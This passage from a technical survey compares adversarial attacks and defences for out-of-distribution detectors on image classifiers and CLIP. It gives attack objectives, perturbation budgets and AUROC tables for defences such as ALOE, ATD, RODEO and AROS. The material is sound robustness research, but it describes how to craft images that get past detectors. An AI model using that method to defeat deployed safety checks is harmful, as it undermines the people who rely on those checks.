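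Yoon and colleagues also searched through out-of-distribution images made by an image generator. CSI did best on synthetic house numbers, with 89.3% to ATOM's 61.6%, but ATOM did better on synthetic faces, with 77.1% to CSI's 48.4%. They reasonably declined to name an overall winner.

The images that one detector handled worst mostly fooled others of a similar design. CSI learns from images without labels, while Outlier Exposure trains a classifier to be unsure about example outliers, and each could reject the images that the other handled worst. This suggests combining detectors that work differently, although an attack on both at once would be a harder test.

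### Competing words and learned prompts

The evidence for newer CLIP detectors is indirect. No one seems to have published an end-to-end attack on NegLabel, which adds thousands of competing words, or on OOD detectors that use learned prompts.

Fort's CLIP score is the closest precedent for NegLabel because it also used competing names. A rough calculation suggests that adding thousands of competing words would not stop a white-box attack either. Suppose the photograph of a bicycle has a similarity of 0.28 to the competing word "bicycle", 0.20 to each of 10,000 other competing words, and at most 0.22 to any task label. At τ = 0.01, the photograph's NegLabel score is about 0.001. If the attack raises its similarity to "dog" to 0.35 and changes nothing else, the score rises to about 0.996. Freiberger and colleagues' optimised images reached similarities of about 0.54, so 0.35 is a modest target.

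*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) tested a related idea against attacks that use CLIP to fool other classifiers. Adding 1,000 unrelated names to the label list that the attacker sees did not protect adequately. Changing the label names reduced the attack's success by at most 5%, so keeping the exact wording secret may not help much.

Competing words can also cause errors without any attack. *NegRefine* (2025) describes a task with the label "daisy" where NegLabel's word list includes "blue-eyed african daisy". CLIP tends to match images more closely to specific names than to general ones, so the detector may reject an image of a daisy. An attacker who wants such an image rejected may need to change it only slightly to make it match the competing name more closely.

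General names can also make detection worse. In 2025, Lee and colleagues added "a photo of a pet" to the outsider sentences for a task on pet breeds, and detection became much worse. A photograph of a beagle matches "a photo of a pet" well, which lowers its score. Adding the equivalent sentences for dishes, birds and dog breeds had the same effect.

They also reworded the task's own label sentences. AUROC tended to fall as the new sentences' embeddings got further from the original ones, with a correlation of about −0.42. Distance accounts for only about 18% of the variation, so a user cannot easily predict which rewording will do harm. According to *OT-DETECTOR* (2025), NegLabel is also highly sensitive to the sentence template and works best with the odd phrase "the nice" before each name. An attacker who can only submit images cannot change these sentences, but the user's choice of wording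 can affect which detector looks best.

The ranking of MCM and NegLabel also changes with the type of image. Peng and colleagues found NegLabel much better than MCM when the task's photographs came from unfamiliar domains. But *COOkeD* (2025) reports that NegLabel often did worse than MCM on tasks such as classifying textures, especially when the outsiders resembled the task's images.

Learned prompts replace handwritten sentences with text inputs optimised on example photographs. *Retrieval-Augmented Prompt for OOD Detection* (2025) describes one such detector, LoCoOp. It treats irrelevant parts of each training photograph as examples of outsiders and learns to separate them from the task's labels. This can improve detection on clean images, but CLIP's image encoder remains as easy to attack as before.

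Even prompts trained to resist attacks provide limited protection. In *TAME* (2026), a CLIP model with such prompts averaged 17.2% accuracy across 11 classification datasets under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and a smaller CLIP model averaged 11.0%. These figures measure classification accuracy, not how often an OOD detector would fail.

### Larger budgets

At larger budgets, most of the differences between detectors disappear. Song, Sehwag and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning*, attacked six detectors at ε = 8/255, with CIFAR-10 as the task. Their attack looked for an image that minimises

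λ · D(x) + cross-entropy( c(x), T )

The first term is new. D is the detector's measure of how unusual the image is, and lowering it gets the image past the detector. The second term is the one Sehwag and colleagues used in 2019 to get a chosen label. Song and colleagues ran between 100 and 1,000 steps, tried several values of λ and reported the best result for the attacker. The table gives FPR95 before and after the attack.

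| Detector | ImageNet | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 24.7% → 100% | 30.3% → 100% | 13.3% → 99.6% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 22.2% → 97.1% | 14.0% → 99.4% | 0% → 45.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 31.1% → 100% | 24.6% → 99.8% | 0% → 71.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 7.3% → 88.7% | 76.5% → 97.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Autoencoder | 53.5% → 82.5% | 93.6% → 99.2% | 0% → 0% |
| Deep-SVDD | 58.6% → 99.5% | 97.9% → 100% | 18.4% → 99.0% |

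Network Agnostophobia, like Outlier Exposure, trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on sample outliers. The autoencoder reconstructs each image and rejects those it reconstructs badly, while Deep-SVDD fits a sphere around the training data's embeddings. On photographs, every detector accepted more than 80% of the attacked images. The autoencoder had the lowest acceptance rate, 82.5% on ImageNet, but it had accepted more than half of those images before the attack.

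The Mahalanobis and autoencoder detectors still rejected all the attacked noise images. Such results may depend on the network. Even without an attack, Outlier Exposure accepted none of the Gaussian noise images on a Wide ResNet but 99.5% of them on a DenseNet.

No ranking of undefended detectors has held across attack budgets and types of out-of-distribution image. The best-supported difference is that relative Mahalanobis was harder to fool than plain Mahalanobis and MSP at ε = 1/255, on out-of-distribution images that resemble the task's own. In later tests at 8/255, relative Mahalanobis failed almost completely. Stoica and colleagues found in 2026 that five other undefended scores all had AUROCs below 18% on CIFAR-10 when an attack at that same budget tried to get out-of-distribution images accepted.

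## Should an altered image of a known class count as out-of-distribution?

A slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should accept it, partly because they use "distribution" in two senses.

If the task's labels define the distribution, as in Ming and colleagues' work, an altered image of a known class is in-distribution and rejecting it is an error. *HALO* (2025), a method for making detectors robust to attack, counts every such rejection as a success for the attacker. Inkawhich and colleagues take the same position and call such a rejection a "silent false negative".

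If the statistics of the training images define the distribution, the altered dog image may fall outside it. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) set out to detect every "abnormal" image, meaning one far from the training data, whether it is naturally unusual or an attacker made it so. On this view, a detector that rejects the altered dog image works as intended.

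### One rejected beagle

Suppose a pet-breed system uses MCM with a threshold of 0.0280. A photograph of a beagle scores 0.0300, so the system accepts it. After an attack, the photograph scores 0.0273 and the system rejects it. Inkawhich and colleagues would count this as a successful attack, while Lee and colleagues would count it as a successful defense.

The disagreement affects how to read published results. With OpenAI's ViT-L/14 as the white-box model, the Away From Start attack had an FNR95 of 93.5% on OxfordPets. If the altered pets are in-distribution, the detector wrongly rejected 93.5% of them. If they are abnormal, those rejections were correct and the detector missed only 6.5%, which would be the FPR95 under this view. The AUROC of 98.6% is also a severe failure under the first view and an excellent result under the second.

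A third standard depends on the classifier's answer rather than on membership. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a monitor should discard incorrect predictions, whatever kind of image caused them. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) proposes nearly the same rule, which is to keep an image if the model's prediction matches what a person would expect and reject it otherwise. The table applies the three standards to an altered image of a dog.

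| What the system does | The label defines membership | Attacked images are abnormal | The prediction decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts it as "dog" | Correct | Detector error | Correct |
| Accepts it as "cat" | Classifier error | Detector error | Detector error |
| Rejects it | Detector error | Correct | Correct only if the label would have been wrong |

In the OxfordPets example, the classifier's top label was right for only 7.0% of the attacked images, so the detector rejected at least 86.5% of them when the classifier also had the breed wrong. By Guérin and colleagues' standard, the detector was right to reject these images, even though the attack had kept the user from getting a correct answer.

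Their standard seems closest to what most users care about, but it makes the right decision depend on the classifier. As *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) explains, a model can handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on familiar ones. A detector could therefore be right to accept an altered image of a dog for one model and reject the same image for another.

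### One method for outsiders and attacks

Lee and colleagues' 2018 detector adds two steps to the Mahalanobis distance. Like ODIN, it first changes the image slightly to make it look more typical. It then measures the distance at several layers of the network and combines the results, using weights that a logistic regression learns from normal and abnormal images. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the detector rejected 54.5% of house-number images at the usual threshold with the distance alone and 96.4% with both steps added.

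The next table gives AUROC on that network. Higher values here are better for the defender. The FGSM attack takes a single gradient step, BIM repeats such steps much as PGD does, and Carlini–Wagner searches for a small change that produces a wrong label.

| Images to reject | Weights learned from the same kind of image | Weights learned from FGSM images |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 99.1% | 95.5% |
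| TinyImageNet | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| BIM attack | 99.6% | 98.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 95.8% | 93.9% |
| DeepFool attack | 91.6% | 78.1% |

The results in the middle column assume that the defender has examples of the exact kind of input the detector will face. Without them, the method is less reliable. When the task was CIFAR-100, it rejected 91.9% of house-number images, but only 41.9% after switching to weights learned from FGSM images. Lee and colleagues' method can detect both out-of-distribution and adversarial images, but each can need different weights.

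Later tests found larger failures. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) adapted the method to a ViT trained on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC against outdoor and indoor scenes was 99% with weights learned from scenes and 3% with weights learned from house numbers. On an older convolutional network, it stayed at 99% in both cases. Krakover and colleagues (2026) retested the method on a ResNet-34. Against PGD, its AUROC was 91.5% when they tuned it for that attack and 13.1% when they did not.

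Capelli and colleagues' own joint detector needs no examples of out-of-distribution images or attacks. It compares the activity in a network's layers with the pattern typical of the predicted class. With a single threshold for all inputs, it still accepted 53% of PGD images, 40% of scenes and 34% of house numbers on the ViT. The team considers it the best overall compromise among the methods they tested, so a dependable joint detector still seems some way off.

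### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

Lorenz and colleagues (2024) accept that an altered image stays in-distribution if the change preserves its meaning, but they still judge a detector by how well it separates attacked images from clean ones.

They also propose adding to the definition that an attacked image must change which parts of the picture the classifier relies on. They measured this with Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that influenced a decision. The criterion fits some attacks badly. DeepFool changed the label of every image, but for many images the heat map hardly changed.

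All four attacks (PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and masked PGD) targeted only the classifier. PGD and FGSM had a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. Masked PGD altered only a random patch (8 by 8 pixels on CIFAR and 60 by 60 on ImageNet) but could change it without limit, so the result was visible. PGD changed the label at least 99.8% of the time, while FGSM's success rate ranged from 59.2% to 95.5% and masked PGD's from 68.1% to 98.8%.

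The table shows AUROC for six of the 16 detectors, using a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K. SCALE, which rescales the network's activations, was the newest of the 16.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | CIFAR-10, masked PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.6% | 81.1% | 86.9% | 74.7% | 70.5% | 22.2% |
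| Energy | 39.6% | 81.0% | 84.7% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 10.6% |
| SCALE | 34.5% | 77.5% | 81.7% | 70.7% | 66.3% | 6.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2% | 82.1% | 85.8% | 75.0% | 68.4% | 48.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.5% | 79.2% | 79.6% | 69.9% | 52.9% | 90.0% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 80.7% | 85.8% | 75.8% | 73.3% | 51.0% |

The two Mahalanobis detectors did unusually well against PGD on ImageNet. The only other result above 90% was ODIN's against FGSM on CIFAR-100, which was barely above it. On CIFAR-10, plain Mahalanobis was the best detector against PGD, but it still accepted 47.8% of the attacked images at the usual threshold.

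Lorenz and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 detectors is ready for real-world use. Someone who thinks an image's true label determines whether it is in-distribution could object that MSP correctly accepted the attacked images, since they show objects from the task, and that only the classifier failed. This objection is consistent, but it does little to help a user who gets a confident wrong label.

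Lorenz and colleagues also propose four levels of testing:

1. Test the detector against strong attacks, which excludes FGSM, and avoid settings that weaken them.
2. Use larger models and more realistic data than a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, preferably ImageNet-1K.
3. Work out a strategy for countering the attack, bearing in mind that attackers can often approximate the gradients of a defence.
4. Test against adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account, or against OOD images altered to look in-distribution.

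Their experiments cover roughly the first two levels. They want every new OOD detector to pass through at least the first, and they do not regard the fourth as the ultimate goal. But the fourth matters most to anyone who relies on a detector for security.

*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (October 2026) shows how much the fourth level can change. It tests a score based on how consistently a classifier keeps its decision when the image changes slightly. Against ordinary PGD at 4/255, the score separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 80%, compared with 10.5% for MSP. An adaptive attack at the same budget lowered the score's AUROC to 9% because it made the attacked images more stable than the clean ones.

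### Using CLIP to spot alterations

Two methods from 2026 use CLIP to look for signs of an attack, without considering whether the image belongs to the task. Krakover and colleagues' detector measures how similar each image is to ten sentences, including "An image with corrupted pixels" and "An image that contains tampering". It uses 200 clean images from the task to find the weighted combination of these similarities that varies most. It then calculates that combination for a new image and uses the result as the image's alteration score.

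The detector's AUROC ranged from 95.4% to 99.7% against PGD across the four attacked classifiers, but only from 62.8% to 86.3% against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Perturbations from these last two attacks tend to follow object edges, whereas those from the other attacks look more like noise, which CLIP is sensitive to.

The detector needs no attacked images to compute its score, but Krakover and colleagues chose its ten sentences by their performance on a validation set. The obvious candidate, "A noisy image", did not work at all. They report no test against an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could use CLIP's gradients to lower the image's similarity to the ten sentences while fooling the classifier, so the published figures probably overstate the protection.

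*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* describes a detector for attacks on CLIP. It compares an image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. It computes 43 measurements from these similarities, such as how evenly the similarities are spread over the seven groups, how far they depart from those of clean images, and how much they change when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network trained on clean and attacked images turns the measurements into a score.

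When the training and test images came from the same type of attack, AUROC was between 91.0% and nearly 100% on three datasets and three CLIP-style models. Training only on PGD images still gave an AUROC of 90.1% to 99.8% on four other attack types. On Tiny-ImageNet with a ViT-B/16, however, plain MSP scored higher than the full detector against four of the five attacks. The full detector also took about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for MSP, because it runs the image encoder on four versions of each image.

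This detector was tested against an attacker who took it into account, and its average AUROC over three attacks was 79.3% on CIFAR-10 and 83.8% on STL-10, another set of photographs in ten categories. Detectors based on distances between embeddings averaged 64.8% to 75.2% in the same comparison. The paper describes the adaptive attack only briefly, so it is hard to know whether a more determined attacker would do better. The consistency score's drop from 80% to 9% is a reason to be cautious about these results.

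### Would a third outcome settle the dispute?

A system could combine a detector of this kind with an ordinary OOD detector and return a label, "outside the task" or "altered". It would no longer have to treat the attacked beagle as either an ordinary pet image or an OOD image. Researchers could report how many attacked images got the right label, a wrong label and each kind of rejection, and FNR95 would no longer have two meanings.

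The third outcome, "altered", would not settle whether rejecting an image is acceptable. An attacker who wants the system to ignore a photograph succeeds whether the system calls it "altered" or "outside the task", unless someone then examines it. Methods trained to keep accepting attacked images of known classes are designed for a different goal, which is to label those images correctly despite the attack.

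Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, offer a compromise in which the cost of a rejection depends on the size of the change. Their example is a self-driving car that rejects an altered speed-limit sign and then needs a person to intervene. One of their cost functions is

cost of rejection = (1 − r/ε)ᵗ

where r is the size of the change, ε is the largest change considered, and t controls how fast the cost falls. With t = 1 and ε = 16/255, rejecting an unaltered image costs 1, as much as a wrong label. Rejecting one altered by 4/255 costs 0.75, and at 16/255 rejection is free.

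How rejections of altered images are scored can change how robust a defence looks. CCAT, a training method from 2020, does well on handwritten digits if rejecting an altered image never counts as an error. It rejected only 1.8% of clean digits and was robust on 75.5% of digits against very large changes of up to 102/255. But Chen and colleagues found that, for 99.3% of the digits, it would reject some change no larger than about 5/255.

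They also prove that rejection can improve robustness on two-class tasks. Any classifier can be modified to reject every image within 4/255 of its decision boundary. Suppose that rejection counts as an error for changes up to 8/255 but not for larger ones up to 16/255. The modified classifier's error rate against changes up to 16/255 is then no higher than the original's against changes up to 12/255. This guaranteed improvement disappears if rejection counts as an error for changes up to 12/255 or more. Whoever runs the system still has to choose how heavily to penalize rejection.

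The choice of standard doesn't matter for OOD→ID attacks, because an altered bicycle accepted as a dog is an error under all three. Rejecting the image either as an unknown class or as altered would prevent the error. An alteration detector could therefore be a useful second defense, but the two CLIP-based methods were tested on attacked images from the task's own classes, not on OOD images altered to pass as those classes.

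Such a barrier would also miss some altered images. The rotations and colour changes that Yoon and colleagues used may not leave the noise-like traces that Krakover and colleagues describe. An attacker who knows about both detectors can add the alteration score to the attack's objective, just as Song and colleagues added an OOD score to theirs. A second threshold can also reject more clean images. If each detector rejects 5% of clean task images, the two together reject between 5% and 10%, depending on how often they reject the same ones.

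## Does training against attacks protect the detector?

Most of the detectors discussed so far use networks trained only on unaltered images. In adversarial training, PGD alters the images at each step to cause as much error as possible, and the network's weights are then updated to reduce that error. A classifier is trained to give the altered images their correct labels, but training a detector also requires images from outside the task and a correct output for them.

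### Attacked images on both sides

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) worked out such a method, ALOE, in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*. Besides the task's own images, it uses a collection of outliers, which are images that stand in for whatever the detector will have to reject. ALOE looks for network weights that minimise

average over ID images of max [ −log p(y | x + δ) ] + λ · average over outliers of max [ H(u, p(x + δ)) ]

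Each maximum is over all perturbations δ with no entry larger than ε in absolute value, and PGD approximates it. The network's softmax output is p, the correct label is y, and H is the cross-entropy between p and the uniform distribution u. The loss therefore trains the network to predict the correct label for attacked ID images and to give every label the same probability for attacked outliers. The weight λ is 0.5.

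Suppose the task has ten labels, and the model gives an attacked outlier a probability of 0.91 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the others. The cross-entropy with the uniform prediction is 4.15, and the lowest possible value is 2.30. Training reduces this loss by flattening the prediction, which moves the outlier's MSP from 0.91 towards 0.10.

The main test altered both the ID and the OOD images, with ε = 1/255, and used AUROC to measure how well the detector separated the two attacked groups. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the AUROC of an ordinary network using MSP from 91.6% to 10.3%. Under attack, adversarial training on ID images alone gave 66.7%, adding unaltered outliers to the training gave 78.4%, and attacking those outliers too, as ALOE does, gave 91.3%.

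That is a large improvement, but at a threshold that accepted 95% of the attacked ID images, the detector still accepted 54.0% of the attacked OOD images. At ε = 4/255, ALOE's AUROC was 75.5% on CIFAR-10 and 89.5% on German traffic signs, which is a much narrower task.

### A stronger test

Two years later, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested ALOE and other defences with end-to-end PGD at ε = 8/255. They trained the defences against attacks of that size and averaged the results over eight sets of OOD images, from handwritten digits to birds. The table shows AUROC with CIFAR-10 classification as the task.

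| Method and score | Clean | Only ID attacked | Only OOD attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, MSP | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Vision transformer, relative Mahalanobis | 95.1% | 42.7% | 44.6% | 2.5% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7% | 54.4% | 55.4% | 25.1% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1% | 61.3% | 64.8% | 41.5% |
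| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

ATOM (2021) aims to resist attacks only on OOD images. OSAD (2020) trains on attacked ID images and adds denoising layers and a network that reconstructs the clean image from the attacked one. HAT (2022) adversarially trains classifiers while trying to preserve accuracy. OpenMax is a detector score that recalibrates the classifier's outputs with a statistical model of each class. ATD is the team's own method.

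Relative Mahalanobis, the most robust score in Fort's test at 1/255, was almost useless here without adversarial training. ATOM had withstood the small pixel changes in Yoon and colleagues' tests, but at 8/255 its AUROC fell below 50% even when the attacker altered only the OOD images, the kind of attack it was designed to resist.

All the earlier defences scored below 50%, worse than guessing, when the attacker altered both ID and OOD images. This is a harsh test, because every comparison is between an ID image whose score the attacker has lowered and an OOD image whose score the attacker has raised. Azizmalayeri and colleagues consider attacks on one group more realistic. Under those attacks, ALOE and HAT did better than chance, though ALOE did only slightly better against altered OOD images, at 53.8%.

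The results also depend on the perturbation budget. At 4/255, with both groups attacked, HAT with OpenMax reached 63.3% and ATD reached 88.3%, while ALOE with MSP was still at 37.3%.

### An attack on the classifier can leave the detector alone

OSAD's developers had tested it by attacking the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues compared that attack with an attack on the detector, altering only the ID images in both cases.

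| Target of the attack | OSAD, classifier accuracy | OSAD, detector AUROC | ATD, classifier accuracy | ATD, detector AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 41.9% | 81.3% | 62.2% | 91.8% |
| Detector | 77.7% | 54.4% | 84.7% | 83.7% |

OSAD's detector had an AUROC of 82.7% on clean images and 81.3% when the attack targeted the classifier. When the attack targeted the detector, AUROC fell to 54.4%, little better than chance. Testing only the classifier attack would therefore overstate the detector's robustness.

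The attack on the detector could often make an image look untypical without changing its label, so OSAD's classifier was still right 77.7% of the time. A good result against attacks on the classifier is weak evidence of protection against attacks on the detector, as it was for the Mahalanobis distance in Lorenz and colleagues' tests.

### Generated features as outliers

ATD addresses a weakness of ALOE, which learns only from the particular outliers it sees. ATD adds a generator, a small network that learns to produce new ones. It works in three steps:

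1. A HAT network, already trained to resist attacks, converts each image x into features f(x).
2. The generator G turns random numbers z into artificial features that resemble those of ID images.
3. A discriminator D estimates the probability that a set of features belongs to the task, and this probability is the detector score.

The discriminator learns to maximise the average of

log D(f(x_in)) + α · log(1 − D(f(x_out))) + (1 − α) · log(1 − D(G(z)))

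after PGD has altered the ID image x_in and the real outlier x_out to make their terms as small as possible. The generator tries to make the last term small by fooling the discriminator. Its output is therefore adversarial already, and PGD does not alter it further. The real outliers came from Food-101, and α was 0.5.

ATD's advantage in the comparison is credible because it was tested with 100 PGD steps, a stronger attack than the 10 steps used for most of the others. With both groups attacked, its AUROC was nearly the same under AutoAttack (68.8%) as under PGD (69.3%). With CIFAR-100 as the task, its AUROC under PGD was 55.3%, only slightly better than chance.

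### Why the choice of outliers matters

Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) instead generate whole images in *RODEO*, which they presented at a conference in 2024. They argue that useful outliers should be varied and close to the task's images without belonging to the task.

A simplified version of their argument shows why distance matters. Suppose a detector measures one number, which averages 0 for ID images and 4 for the OOD images it will receive, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Training with outliers that also average 4 puts the boundary halfway, at 2. An attacker who can lower the number by 0.5 then gets about 7% of OOD images accepted as ID. Training with outliers that average 8 moves the boundary to 4, and the same attacker gets about 69% accepted.

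To generate closer outliers, RODEO first finds words close in meaning to each label, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". It then adds noise to an ID image and has a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) rebuild it, while a version of CLIP steers the image towards the new description. RODEO discards results that still match the original label too well, then adversarially trains a classifier with one extra class for the outliers. The output for that class is the detector score.

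Mirzaei and colleagues varied only the choice of outliers in tests on tasks with a single ID category. The table shows AUROC before and after an attack on both groups.

| Outliers used in training | CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Head CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4% → 15.2% | 60.1% → 11.6% | 59.0% → 0.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% → 69.3% | 90.0% → 42.8% | 61.8% → 1.3% |
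| RODEO's generated images | 87.4% → 70.2% | 99.4% → 94.6% | 87.3% → 68.6% |

Ordinary photographs worked about as well as generated ones for CIFAR-10 but gave almost no protection for CT scans, presumably because no photograph in ImageNet looks much like a scan. RODEO did not solve every such case, and its AUROC under attack was only 14.9% on images of industrial parts with defects.

In the more usual test, with all of CIFAR-10 as the task and several OOD datasets, RODEO fell from 93.2% to 69.5% under an attack at ε = 8/255. ATD reached 69.1% under the same attack, so the generated images brought no clear gain there. With CIFAR-100 as the task, RODEO did better than ATD, at 64.7% compared with 54.8%.

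### Embeddings that return to a resting point

AROS, a 2024 method by Mirzaei and Mathis, tries to undo an attack's effect inside the network. It takes a classifier adversarially trained on ID images, removes the final layer, and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the embeddings of each class. It then uses points from the sparse edges of these distributions as artificial OOD embeddings, so it needs no outlier images.

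The next layer treats an embedding z as the state of a system that changes over time according to an equation learned in training:

dz/dt = h(z)

A point where h(z) = 0 is an equilibrium, because a system that starts there stays there. AROS needs stable equilibria, meaning that a state slightly away from one moves back to it. In the simplest case, h(z) = −(z − z*), where z* is the equilibrium, a displacement of 0.8 shrinks to about 0.04 after three units of time. AROS trains h so that ID and artificial OOD embeddings lie near stable equilibria, and a final layer with perpendicular weights helps keep the two groups apart.

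Mirzaei and Mathis attacked both groups with 1,000 PGD steps at ε = 8/255. They used CIFAR-10 as the task and CIFAR-100 as the only OOD data, which is a harder test than an average over OOD datasets that include handwritten digits. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOE | 78.8% | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| ATD | 82.0% | 37.1% | 36.2% |
| RODEO | 75.6% | 37.8% | 35.9% |
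| AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% | 78.9% |

ATD and RODEO each scored almost 70% in the tests averaged over several datasets, but less than 40% here. Much of their apparent robustness seems to come from OOD images that are easy to tell apart from CIFAR-10. Even AROS had an FPR95 of 45.2% under attack.

Most of the gain in robustness came from the stability terms in the training objective. Without them, the same layers had an AUROC of 17.6% under attack. But these terms encourage stability rather than guarantee it, and the underlying theorem covers only states near an equilibrium. An attack that moves the embedding far enough could make it settle at the wrong equilibrium. The evidence that AROS is robust therefore comes from the attacks it has withstood, including a stronger, adaptive form of AutoAttack, under which it scored 76.4%.

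### A high score from a weaker test

SaGD appears to do better still. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) reports that its AUROC on the CIFAR-10 task, averaged over six OOD datasets, is 95.8% on clean images and 94.7% under PGD at ε = 8/255.

SaGD trains only on attacked ID images and represents them in two curved spaces. One is the surface of a sphere, and the other is a hyperbolic space, which suits data that branch into categories and subcategories. Adversarial training tends to make the loss change abruptly when the weights change slightly, which hinders learning, so SaGD uses sharpness-aware minimisation. At each step, it moves the weights a little in the direction that increases the loss most, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This favours weights for which the loss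 stays low when they change slightly. The detector score is the distance from an image's embedding to its kth-nearest training embedding.

The 94.7% is not comparable with the results for ATD, RODEO or AROS. Li and colleagues used ready-made attacks from a standard software toolbox and describe none that targets SaGD's own distance score. Their other results suggest that these attacks were weak against detectors. An undefended Mahalanobis detector still had an AUROC of 73.6% under their PGD attack, whereas Azizmalayeri and colleagues' attack reduced the AUROC of one on a vision transformer to zero. With CIFAR-100 as the task, SaGD's AUROC was higher under PGD (88.1%) than on clean images (87.3%), although an effective attack on the detector would have lowered it.

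SaGD may still be robust, since training that smooths the loss could also make the embeddings harder for an attack to move. The published tests cannot establish whether it is robust, for the same reason that OSAD's tests could not.

Even end-to-end tests of the same defence can give different results. With CIFAR-10 as the task and both in-distribution and OOD images attacked at 8/255, ALOE's AUROC was 28.7% in Azizmalayeri and colleagues' test, 5.0% in Mirzaei and colleagues' and 16.1% in Mirzaei and Mathis's. The teams used different OOD datasets, numbers of attack steps and versions of ALOE. A difference of ten or twenty points between defences from separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

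### What a certificate guarantees

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate, by contrast, is a mathematical proof that no change within the budget can raise an image's score above a stated value. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein developed GOOD, a training method that provides such proofs, in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020).

As Azizmalayeri and colleagues explain, GOOD uses a technique similar to interval bound propagation, which calculates the lowest and highest values that each part of the network can produce. Suppose two pixels, a and b, have values of 0.5 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Then a lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and b lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so a unit that computes 2a − 3b + 1 must produce a value between 0.9 and 1.9. Repeating this through every layer gives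 an upper limit on the network's confidence. If that limit is 0.30 for a photograph of a bicycle and the detector's threshold is 0.50, no permitted change can get the photograph accepted.

The limits are often looser than necessary. If two units both pass on the first pixel's value, subtracting one from the other always gives zero. But the method tracks each unit separately, so it allows for any result from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors build up over many layers, and the calculated limit can end up far above any confidence an attacker could reach. GOOD therefore has to train the network both to classify images and to keep the limits low.

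The guarantee applies to one image and one type of change, so it does not cover the rotations and shifts that fooled GOOD in Yoon and colleagues' tests. It also covers only attempts to get OOD images accepted. The ALOE paper points out that GOOD and other early work did little to address attacks that get ID images rejected.

Later, *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free* (2021) introduced ProoD, which combines an ordinary classifier with a separate certified detector so that the classifier loses less accuracy. In 2022, Azizmalayeri and colleagues judged that certified defences still could not compete with adversarial training against perturbations of 8/255. Random smoothing at test time can also provide certificates without this kind of training.

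### What the protection costs

Adversarial training usually makes detection worse when nobody is attacking. Mirzaei and Mathis compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one, using MSP to separate CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. AUROC on clean images dropped from 87.9% to 79.3%, while AUROC under attack rose only from 0% to 16.0%. A user who rarely faces attacks would lose more than they gain from adversarial training.

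Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide broader evidence in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They ran 21 detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet in different ways, without attacking the test images. The networks with stronger adversarial training were less accurate, and detectors generally worked less well on them. MSP's performance fell much more than that of nearest-neighbour distance. Krumpl and colleagues observe that adversarial training narrows the gaps between a network's raw label scores, and MSP depends on those gaps.

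The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone, so the best detector for an ordinary network may not be the best after adversarial training. Regaining accuracy does not guarantee better detection either. Among the networks at least as accurate as the standard ResNet-50, higher accuracy went with slightly worse detection.

The loss of classification accuracy depends on the task and the budget. At a budget of 1/255, ALOE lowered accuracy only from 94.1% to 93.9% on CIFAR-10, but from 75.3% to 71.6% on CIFAR-100.

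Training against attacks also takes longer. With ten PGD steps per image, each update needs about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. This is manageable for small images. ATD took five hours to train on a single consumer graphics card, and its feature extractor took about nine more. For a model the size of CLIP, an elevenfold increase would be prohibitive for nearly all users.

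ALOE and ATD also need outlier images, which someone has to collect and then filter to remove any that belong to the task. Chen and colleagues used 80 million small web images and had to remove those that also appear in CIFAR. RODEO generates its outlier images instead, while AROS and SaGD don't use any.

### From CIFAR to foundation models

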